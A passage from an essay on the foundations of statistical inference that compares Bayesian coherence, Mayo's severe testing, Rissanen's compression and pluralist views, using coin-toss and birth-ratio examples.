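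The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results like these to justify induction itself. Nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, but someone who weights methods by their past success will do nearly as well as the best method available to them. This is an answer to a sceptic who has no better method to offer, but the guarantee doesn't cover methods that nobody has thought to include.

### Universal methods and universal norms

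Putnam's argument and the no-free-lunch theorems show that no method is best on every problem. A norm, such as "update your prior by conditioning", is a standard for judging methods or conclusions, and one norm could apply everywhere even if no method is best everywhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Samir Okasha, who rejects universal rules for learning from data but accepts conditioning, because its result depends on prior beliefs as well as data. The theorems therefore don't refute the Bayesian norm, or any other norm that takes assumptions as an input. Yang's theorem, on the conflict between finding the true model and achieving the best worst-case error, also limits methods rather than norms.

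Edwin Jaynes and Dennis Lindley believed that probability theory is the only consistent way to reason under uncertainty, and that other methods are good to the extent that they agree with it. The best support for this view comes from coherence arguments. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a strict version in which conditioning is the only rational way to combine a given prior with the data, so good performance isn't an issue. In *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), Lindley granted that progress depends on constructing a probability model and that the probabilities are personal, so coherent people may disagree. Jaynes wanted the available information to determine the prior, but maximum entropy and his other rules cover only some kinds of information.

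Limited computing power is a further difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that a learner with unlimited resources could commit to a universal prior at the start and would naturally be Bayesian. A limited learner has to think of new hypotheses as it goes along, so practical methods tend to mix Bayesian and frequentist features. A method that comes closer to an ideal isn't always better, as the truncated versions of Solomonoff's method show, and this weakens the Bayesian defence that the ideal is right and people fall short of it.

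**Error control.** Deborah Mayo's standard is severe testing, under which data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Nine heads in 12 planned tosses are fairly good evidence that θ exceeds 0.5, because a fair coin gives fewer heads 93% of the time. They are poor evidence that θ exceeds 0.7, because a coin with θ = 0.7 gives fewer heads 51% of the time. Her best argument is that a procedure that would have approved the claim whether or not it was true provides no evidence for it, however well the claim fits the data. She accepts that a low long-run error rate isn't enough, since the test must also have been a good check in the case at hand. Severity is not the probability that a claim is true, and calculating it requires knowing the experiment's plan, so she must dispute Birnbaum's theorem.

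Rissanen's standard, compression, doesn't assume that any model is true. This is an advantage because analysts can measure a code length on the data they have but can never check that a model is true. However, Rissanen accepted that no mechanical procedure finds the best class of models, so the analyst has to supply the class, just as a Bayesian supplies a prior. Code lengths also can't settle questions about causes, as the trial and the registry showed.

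### Different standards for different questions

Pluralists think looking for one standard confuses several questions, such as those Royall separated. For the 98,451 births, the likelihood ratio of 13 measures the evidence for θ = 0.5036 against θ = 0.5, the 95% posterior probability of θ = 0.5 describes what someone with that prior should believe, and the p-value of 0.023 describes how the test behaves over repeated samples. Helland and colleagues also see no contradiction between the schools, because they take frequentist statistics to describe the uncertainty of a measuring procedure and Bayesian statistics that of the quantity measured.

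Bradley Efron's 1986 essay *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* gave practical reasons for using frequentist methods, with examples of data analyses in which frequentist solutions were easy and Bayesian ones difficult. He conceded that the Bayesian approach was philosophically superior, but thought that the practical advantages of its rivals had so far outweighed this. His work on batting averages combines the two approaches by estimating a prior from the data and judging the results by a frequentist measure.

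Gelman uses Bayesian models but doesn't think inference consists only of conditioning. He and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian practice resembles the testing of scientific theories. The analyst fits a model, compares the data with simulations from it, and changes the model if they disagree. This accounts for how people discover that all their hypotheses are wrong, which the strict Bayesian norm leaves out. But no theorem determines which discrepancies matter or when to stop revising.

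Pluralism is weakest when someone has to act on a single answer. A scientist deciding whether to look for a cause of the surplus of boys can't follow both the posterior probability and the p-value when they conflict. Royall's division clarifies what each number means but doesn't settle which should guide the decision. Lindley's argument is strong here, because a decision requires weighing how probable the difference is against the consequences of being wrong. It is less strong for a regulator who sets rules for many companies with conflicting interests and beliefs, and who has reason to limit error rates whoever's prior is right.
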